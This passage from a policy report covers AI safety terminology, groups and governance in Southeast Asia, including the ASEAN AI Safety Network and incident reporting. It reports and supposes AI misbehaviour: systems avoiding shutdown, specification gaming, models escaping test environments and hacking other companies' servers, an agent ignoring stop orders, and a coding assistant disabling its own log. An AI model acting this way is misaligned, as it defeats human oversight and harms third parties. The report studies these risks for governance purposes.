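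"Superintelligence" may be the most misleading of the three, because *super* is also casual Indonesian for "very". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. A reader who sees *larangan kecerdasan super* in a headline could take it for a ban on very clever software, which would sound absurd to someone who finds chatbots useful. The Thai phrase is clearer because it refers to intelligence above that of humans.

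### Who talks about it

Much of the talk about extinction reaches the region through foreign speakers. *AI expert warns rushing superintelligence development could lead to human extinction* (2025), published by the English-language technology site DigiconAsia, reports remarks by Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. DigiconAsia took the remarks from a report in Business Insider, an American publication.

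The article explains superintelligence in brackets as AI that "outthinks humans in all domains", and Soares refers to solving "the AI alignment problem". However, the subheading describes deception and catastrophe as things research is "progressively showing" about superintelligence. No superintelligence existed to study in 2025, so the subheading presents a forecast as a research finding. Readers who notice may trust the rest of the article less.

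In June 2026 the same site featured an article titled "Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?" The word "rivalry" makes the danger sound like a contest between other countries that Southeast Asians are watching from outside.

Local speakers have tended to use foreign evidence or to discuss a slightly different subject. Gobind Singh Deo credited Anthropic when he told Malaysia's parliament about systems that avoid shutdown, and the Malaysian guidelines quote Stephen Hawking. When Indonesia's minister met Yoshua Bengio, CNN Indonesia's headline called Bengio the *Bapak AI*, "father of AI". Ngo Di Lan, writing in English, applied the term "existential risks" to autonomous weapons.

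These few cases can't represent the press in any of the four languages, but they do show that local speakers and outlets can present ideas that aren't local. Gobind described the problem in plain Malay, though the tests had taken place in an American laboratory. The DigiconAsia article appeared on a site for Asian readers but contained little that would have been unfamiliar to an American reader.

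### AI Safety Indonesia

Local groups can do more than the press to explain AI safety ideas. AI Safety Indonesia describes itself as a consortium of government agencies, companies and universities. Its *Safeguarding Indonesia's Digital Future with Culturally-Aware AI Red Teaming* reports plans for three rounds of training courses, annual competitions and a symposium. The group has held a webinar on an Indonesian AI safety framework and works with AI safety groups for Asia, Korea and India.

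Mansur Arief, a researcher at Stanford University's Center for AI Safety, speaks for the project in the article. He says the group is bringing foreign material to Indonesia, including white papers from Stanford, and books and presentations from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement. A student who read this material would come across extinction and loss of control. The article doesn't mention translation, so for now the material may be accessible mainly to Indonesians who read English.

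The group describes AI safety mostly in terms of security. It presents red teaming as a way to find weaknesses before malicious actors do, and gives the example of an Indonesian bank's chatbot that revealed sensitive information when a request mixed Indonesian and English. It also argues that foreign models lack training in Indonesian languages and customs, which fits the results of the regional safety tests.

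The article uses "aligned" once, to describe testing schedules that fit Indonesia's cybersecurity rules, and never uses "alignment" in the AI sense. It uses "human oversight" to mean people checking the results of automated tests, which is useful but different from being able to stop a system that a bank or hospital has put into service.

In one passage, AI Safety Indonesia comes very close to describing the alignment problem. It argues that AI is hard to secure partly because nobody has specified clearly what a system should and shouldn't do, so testers can't always tell a failure from normal operation. Researchers call this goal misspecification. AI Safety Indonesia then describes it as an ambiguity that attackers can exploit, but the more basic problem is that a system can exploit it without an attacker, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did with the missing article.

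Emphasizing security may be sensible for a young group. A bank manager in Jakarta has a budget for preventing data leaks and probably none for alignment. Testers hired to look for leaks could also check whether the bank's AI agent stops when told to, which the bank would want to know even if it had never heard of alignment.

Arief also worries that Indonesians are more confident about AI than their knowledge warrants. An international index cited in the article ranks them among the people most confident that they understand AI, although the country produces few models and little research. But Pew's face-to-face figures suggest that the confident Indonesians may be the ones in online panels, since over two-fifths of the country has not heard of AI. The confident group needs a course on red teaming, but people who have not heard of AI need a basic introduction to it.

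There are also civic and religious routes to AI safety ideas that don't require a reader to first accept that AI might cause extinction. EngageMedia's Thai translator, Teerada Na Jatturas, started from privacy and civil rights, and the Islamic page in Malaysia's guidelines starts from stewardship.

### Why scams, jobs and data get more attention

Experience is the simplest explanation and the best supported. In the ISEAS survey, 51.4 per cent of respondents named global scam operations as a top geopolitical concern, nearly as many as named American leadership under Donald Trump (51.9 per cent). Roupakia and colleagues found that privacy, digital security and human rights were the most common themes in reported AI incidents in the region. People whose relatives have lost savings to fake video calls can want action on deepfakes without having a theory of AI risk.

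Indonesians' wishes for regulation follow the same pattern. In a survey by the news site kumparan, 84 per cent wanted AI rules to cover personal data, according to Databoks' *Important aspects of AI regulation in Indonesia according to the public*. Copyright and fraud such as deepfakes came next at 74 per cent each, followed by transparency, bias and the protection of children, all just over 50 per cent. None of these is about stopping an AI system. But people can mostly choose only from the options a pollster offers. ISEAS's list of the region's main challenges, for example, has eight options, from climate change to human rights, and AI isn't one of them, so the responses can't show whether the region's elite worries about AI.

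Optimism about AI in developing countries may also reflect an expectation that it will bring growth and opportunities, as GZERO Media suggests. This explains governments' optimism better than the public's. Vietnam's law and Indonesia's roadmap devote much of their text to building an industry, and governments that hope to attract data centres have an obvious reason to say little about extinction. Indonesian and Filipino workers, however, are among those most worried about their jobs.

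Limited media freedom is a weaker explanation than it may seem. Journalists in several of these countries take a legal risk if they criticise the monarchy, the ruling party or the security services, which could well reduce coverage of state surveillance. Censors seem to have less reason to object to articles about a foreign AI system going rogue, and ministers in Malaysia and Indonesia have themselves raised the unexpected behaviour of AI systems. State control of the press might still matter indirectly if editors fill their pages with official speeches that are mainly about investment.

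A shortage of translated material probably limits the general public's understanding of AI risk, but the evidence is indirect. kumparan's *Indonesia AI Report 2025* (2025) found that the public understood AI's practical benefits but not fully how it works or its possible risks. Lack of translation explains much less about policymakers' understanding. In the ISEAS survey, 67.8 per cent of respondents named foreign online news among their main sources, although only half did in Vietnam. Indonesian officials had also encountered the alignment problem at Bletchley Park before the 2023 circular omitted it.

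Some people may have considered existential risk and found it unconvincing. Malaysia's science ministry is the clearest example, since it argues against the idea in its guidelines instead of ignoring it. The kumparan report found that most people saw AI as a tool, not as an *ancaman* ("threat") that would replace humans. That isn't good evidence of reasoned doubt about existential risk, because the same people understood the risks poorly, and being replaced at work is different from losing control of AI.

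A fairly cheap survey could help show whether people doubt the risk or lack information about it. The Harvard study surveyed people before and after a public event on existential risk. Researchers could do the same in Yogyakarta or Da Nang, with local speakers arguing both sides in Indonesian or Vietnamese. If the audience left more worried about losing control of AI, lack of information would look like a large part of the explanation. If they understood the argument and still cared more about scams, reasoned doubt would be a much more likely explanation.

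## Southeast Asia in regional and international AI safety cooperation

ASEAN has agreed to create an AI safety network with a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, and was still setting it up in late 2026. Singapore takes part in almost all global cooperation on AI safety, but most of its neighbours are involved in little of it. This affects who in the region hears about new ideas and who has a say in the words governments choose for them.

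### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Malaysia proposed the ASEAN AI Safety Network while it chaired ASEAN in 2025. That August, Kao (2025), in *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*, described it as a step towards "institutionalising AI safety, ethics, and governance principles". ASEAN's leaders adopted the founding declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October and named the network ASEAN AI SAFE for short. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes it as voluntary, so it is soft law like the two guides.

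The ASEAN AI Safety Network's mandate is mainly to share knowledge. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) lists sharing best practices, capacity building, research, and work with industry and ASEAN's Dialogue Partners (outside countries with formal ties to ASEAN). Yeoh and Tan, in *Malaysia’s role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia*, add two more aims: making members' approaches to AI safety compatible and giving the region a single voice in global talks. They argue that a bloc of 700 million people would have a better chance in negotiations with technology companies and stronger states. Neither account mentions a power to inspect companies or test models before release.

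The leaders left the network's funding and working arrangements to the digital ministers. Malaysia was to bring them a formal proposal, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026. The secretariat is to be based in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). No published budget or cost-sharing formula was found. In July, Kao was still promising that ASEAN would formally establish the network "within this year", according to ASEAN's *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026).

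By early December, we had found no announcement of a launch, nor any research or test results in the network's name. A slow start is normal for a body that eleven governments have to approve. The network's budget matters more than its launch date, because a secretariat with a few staff can run workshops and keep a list of contacts but can't test a frontier model.

The network's idea of safety is broad. The opening of the declaration refers to AI's potential and "its associated risks" without specifying the risks (ASEAN, 2025). CADE's summary says that strengthening AI safety matters for citizens' rights, public trust and ASEAN's competitiveness. Malaysia counted the network among the Priority Economic Deliverables of its year as chair, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). Such a broad mandate would allow work on loss of control,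 but the network could also spend years on workshops about chatbot bias. The ministers will have to decide what to prioritise when they choose the work programme.

The name "ASEAN AI Safety Network" could create different expectations in different languages. A literal Malay version would be *Rangkaian Keselamatan AI ASEAN*, in which *keselamatan* can mean safety or security. An Indonesian translator would have to choose between *keselamatan* and *keamanan*, and Indonesian readers might well expect *Jaringan Keamanan AI ASEAN* to be a cyber defence unit.

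### The Philippines as chair in 2026

The Philippines, which succeeded Malaysia as ASEAN chair, concentrated on helping businesses use AI. It planned a leaders' declaration on AI for small firms that would include an action plan, but no report was found that the leaders had adopted the declaration. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that Singapore intends to build on the Philippine work when it takes over as chair.

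Besides the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, the Philippines' year as ASEAN chair included a commitment by India and ASEAN to use AI responsibly and ethically in disaster management. The commitment covers risk assessment, early warning and response coordination, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026).

That commitment presents AI as a tool against disasters, but the tool can fail in the ways that worry safety researchers. For example, developers might reward a flood-warning system in Luzon for avoiding false alarms. The system could then learn to withhold warnings whenever the evidence is doubtful, and its record would look excellent until it missed a flood. Responsible use would require officials to test for this failure and let a human forecaster issue a warning without the system. So the Philippine year produced at least one setting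 where ASEAN could work on alignment and human oversight without using either term.

### Who has joined what

The table covers the main summit texts and bodies. "Not confirmed" means that no reliable list of Southeast Asian participants was found, though some may have taken part.

| Text or body | Southeast Asian participants |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore |
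| Seoul leaders' declaration and statement on safety science, May 2024 | Singapore |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore |
| Paris summit statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, February 2025 | At least Cambodia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Singapore |
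| Expert panel of the *International AI Safety Report* | Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Not confirmed; members serve as individuals, not for governments |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026 | Singapore spoke; the dialogue is open to all UN members |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Singapore |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, November 2026 | None |

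Hosts choose which governments to invite to the summits, so a government's absence doesn't show that it was uninterested. Ee and Kraprayoon describe the summits as "club-based" and point out that Singapore chaired a session at Bletchley while Thailand and Vietnam were absent. Two years after Bletchley, Vietnam passed the region's first general AI law. The law's drafters had no part in wording the Bletchley Declaration, though they could read it online.

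Countries that sign a declaration may not repeat its ideas in their own guidance. Indonesia joined the declaration but left the declaration's warning about control out of its 2023 circular.

The two Paris texts are easy to confuse. The first came out of a summit in February 2025, where the emphasis moved from safety to inclusion and sustainability. The second, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), was an agreement between nine governments and nine companies. It covers "model misalignment, including loss of control", and commits developers to having ways to shut their models down, even during training. It has no Southeast Asian signatories, but this is weak evidence about the region's views, since Germany, Australia and many others didn't sign either.

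### Singapore as convener

Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It has since done much of this cooperative work, including leading the joint test of models in ten languages. It also runs the International Scientific Exchange for AI Safety, an annual forum where researchers agree on research priorities for the field. Lee (2026) explains in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* that they set out their conclusions in the Singapore Consensus.

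The first edition of the Consensus, in 2025, divided safety research into risk assessment, development and control. If a bank in Manila used an AI agent to make payments, for example, researchers in risk assessment would measure how often it might send money to the wrong account and how much damage that would do. Researchers in development, which includes alignment, would look for ways to train the agent to do what the bank wants. Researchers in control would study how to monitor it after release and stop it if the training hadn't worked. Control is one of the three main parts of the Consensus, whereas ASEAN's 2025 guide covers it in a few lines.

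A small state can host this discussion partly because American and Chinese researchers can both attend. The Consensus is also easier to agree on because it is a list of research topics, which doesn't oblige anyone to regulate a company or share a secret. For the same reason, it is not a regional position, and ministries in Laos and Cambodia have no obligation to act on it.

Singapore's work on standards may reach its neighbours more directly. AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) reports that two Singaporean agencies proposed an international standard for testing generative AI in April 2026. Ng Cher Pong, who heads one of them, said that standards let governments, laboratories and workers "all speak the same language". He meant this figuratively, but a standard could also help translators, because a good one has to define what counts as a failure, and a term is much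 easier to translate when it comes with a definition.

Singapore had a different emphasis at the UN's dialogue in Geneva in July. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, spoke about what the country had learnt from promoting AI adoption, beginning with infrastructure and data (Teo (2026), in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention at the Global Dialogue*). This is unsurprising, since the session was about the benefits of AI.

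### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged AI companies to slow the development of more capable models. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call. Singapore's ministers responded to the debate within two weeks.

Teo wrote on 17 September that AI might need something like the safety regime for civil aviation, with its thousands of standards and regulations. She said the safeguards would take time and that Singapore would build them as it adopted AI. Neither Lee nor AsiaOne reports that she supported or opposed a slowdown. "Safeguards must keep pace" could mean working faster on safety or more slowly on capabilities, but all of Teo's examples were of faster work on safety.

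Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was the only Southeast Asian among the 22 leaders and ministers named in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It was published on 21 September and stayed open for other leaders to endorse. It calls for mandatory testing before release and for governments to explore a new international institution that would convene states when models reach certain capability levels. The day after it was published, Wong wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", as quoted in AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026).

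Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the UN on 26 September that it was too late to ask for a pause, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. He wanted institutions instead, and suggested exploring a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets principles and creates bodies to work out the details, as the UN's climate convention did. Balakrishnan named loss of control of autonomous systems as one of three sources of risk, along with weapons of mass destruction in the hands of rogue actors and political and economic disruption.

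The headline changed Balakrishnan's word "safeguards" to "safety". At the International Atomic Energy Agency, safeguards are checks on whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Balakrishnan mentioned the agency as a model for setting technical standards, so he may not have meant inspections. Indonesia's nuclear regulator borrowed the term as *seifgard*, but a journalist would more likely write *pengamanan* ("securing"), which has the same root as *keamanan* ("security"). Indonesian readers could then take a proposal for a treaty on AI safeguards to be about cybersecurity.

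We found no response from the other ten ASEAN governments to the calls for a slowdown. The closest was Gobind Singh Deo's October statement to Malaysia's parliament about systems that avoid shutdown, but he was explaining a domestic bill. Governments may see little reason to comment on how fast companies based in California develop AI, but the pace does affect their countries. Slower progress would give Vietnam more time to find qualified assessors for its new law, and might make small firms in Cebu wait longer for better tools.

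Some writers in the region did respond to the related talks between Washington and Beijing. *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (Phar and Li, 2026), published in The Jakarta Post, argued that a hotline between the two capitals would manage superpower crises but would not protect Southeast Asia from the "collateral damage of frontier tech".

### Local approaches, present harms and loss of control

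*AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) makes the fullest case for a regional approach. Brookings, an American think tank, published it with AI Safety Asia, which Chua co-founded. The report covers eleven countries and draws on six roundtables with officials, companies, academics and civil society. It argues that each country should fit its rules to its own circumstances while ASEAN harmonises their approaches. It lists open-source development and multilingual models among the region's existing strengths.

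This approach includes severe risks. Chua and colleagues call for more regional work on catastrophic risk management and identify the lack of national plans for managing AI risks as a policy gap. However, almost any omission can be defended as adapting a rule to local circumstances, so it helps to ask whether those circumstances change what the rule has to do. The safety benchmarks showed that a test for harmful answers has to be different in Thai, but an off switch serves the same purpose in any country.

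Others put more weight on present harms and basic capacity. Yeoh and Tan point to scam compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia, which have adopted AI to automate their work. Yeoh and Tan put losses to online scams at $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023, and report estimates that criminals had trafficked more than 200,000 people and forced them to carry out the fraud. These figures cover the whole industry, so they don't show how much AI added to the harm. Even so, governments would find it hard to justify to the victims why they should first study a danger that may never arrive.

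*If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) treats accountability as the immediate problem. An industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked Vietnam for an 18-month moratorium just before the country's AI law took effect. Kashyap accepts that companies may need time to comply, but argues that governments should meanwhile settle which records a bank or hospital keeps, what its supplier has to disclose and who responds when a model changes or fails. An investigator would need the same records after a loss of control over an AI system, though the case for these measures doesn't depend on a belief in runaway AI.

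The case for also preparing for loss of control became stronger in 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a confined test environment, connected to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. In August, Meta reported that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's systems, and in September, Anthropic disclosed four cases of unauthorised access. ASEAN's 2025 guide had treated AI acting independently of human constraints as a question for the future.

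Hugging Face was the model's victim even though it had neither built nor run it, and the same could happen to a web-hosting company in Da Nang. The company's engineers would see a break-in and look for a human attacker. If nobody in Hanoi had thought about loss of control, the ministry might not know that it should call an AI laboratory, or which one.

One can reasonably reply that the 2026 incidents happened during tests, that none had a reported victim in Southeast Asia, and that a ministry with a few AI specialists has little influence over a laboratory abroad. Even Ee and Kraprayoon, who argue that exclusion from global talks makes the region more vulnerable to frontier AI, are mostly concerned with criminals, terrorists and foreign spies. In early 2025 they called AI agents "mediocre" because agents in one trial completed scams from start to finish only 36 per cent of the time. Agents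 have improved a great deal since, so even an official who works only on scams will soon have to understand autonomous systems.

The dispute is mostly about money and staff, and it looks smaller once the cheap measures are separated from the expensive ones. A list of emergency contacts at AI companies, a legal power to demand logs and an agreed phrase for a system that won't stop would cost very little and wouldn't require taking investigators off scam cases. Testing frontier models is expensive, and most ASEAN members would do better to share that work through Singapore's institute or the new network.

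### Reporting "serious AI safety incidents"

Unclear wording could do the most practical damage in incident reporting. The call that Wong signed asks for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" but doesn't define such incidents. Yeoh and Tan also want Southeast Asian countries to cooperate on monitoring incidents.

Two ASEAN members could agree to report every "serious AI safety incident" to the ASEAN secretariat and still report different kinds of events. If Country A gives the job to its data protection office, and the local word for safety also means security, the staff might report data breaches. If Country B gives the job to a new AI institute, the institute might report cases where a model does something its operators didn't expect.

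| Event | Country A reports it | Country B reports it |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies 200,000 customer records from an AI company's server. | Yes | No |
| An AI agent at a waterworks keeps adjusting chemical levels after staff order it to stop. The water stays drinkable. | No | Yes |
| During a test, a model leaves its test environment and copies files from another company's server. | Yes | Yes |
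| Fraudsters use a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's bank account. | No | No |
| A bank's AI coding assistant turns off its own activity log to finish a job faster. No data leaks. | No | Yes |
| A clinic's chatbot shows a stranger a patient's file because staff gave it access to the wrong folder. | Yes | No |

Because each country sends in three reports, the secretariat could conclude that they have much the same problems, even though only one kind of event appears on both lists. Country A's figures don't show any cases of AI systems ignoring instructions, and Country B's omit data losses at AI companies. The fraud against the pensioner, the kind of incident that people in the region worry about most, appears on neither list because the fraudsters didn't break into a database and the voice software did what they told it to.

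Even the event that both countries report could cause trouble. If the test took place in Country B and the server was in Country A, Country B would report that a model had left its test environment, while Country A would report a theft by an unknown hacker. Nobody would have a reason to connect the two reports, so the police in Country A might spend months looking for a human hacker.

A shared definition could start with the outcome: an event in which an AI system, or someone using or attacking one, causes serious harm or could easily have done so. The report form would then have boxes for what happened, and officials could tick more than one:

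- The system acted outside its set limits, or kept running after an order to stop.
- The system made a harmful mistake while working within its limits.
- Someone gained access to the system or its data without permission.
- Someone used the system to commit a crime or cause harm.

All six events would now qualify if officials agree that the waterworks and bank incidents came close enough to serious harm. The case of the model that left its test environment meets two criteria, and the pensioner's case meets one. If both countries also recorded the time and the computer addresses involved, the secretariat could match their reports of the same incident.

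The boxes are also easier to translate than "AI safety incident". The first could be *Sistem AI bertindak di luar batas yang ditetapkan atau tetap berjalan setelah diperintahkan berhenti* in Indonesian and *Sistem AI bertindak di luar had yang ditetapkan atau terus berjalan selepas diarahkan berhenti* in Malay. Neither version contains a word for safety, security or alignment, so the two countries have much less to interpret differently.

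The Paris Declaration comes closer to this than the September call does. Its signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents and to share information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents", a phrase that distinguishes the two kinds. They also want to share "precursor signals of serious harm", which would cover the waterworks, where nobody was hurt. Aviation authorities learn a great deal from near misses, when two aircraft come too close but land safely. An AI reporting system limited to incidents with casualties would miss the equivalent warnings. Vietnam's law already counts some events that only threaten serious damage.

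A definition wide enough to cover every odd answer from a chatbot would overwhelm a small office with paperwork and teach the secretariat nothing. Companies will resist describing weaknesses that a rival or a hacker could use, and no government is likely to report on its own army's AI systems. The members could begin with a duty that covers only the first and third boxes, with confidential reports and a few worked examples in each national language. They would still have to argue about what "serious" means, but they would have the same events in mind.
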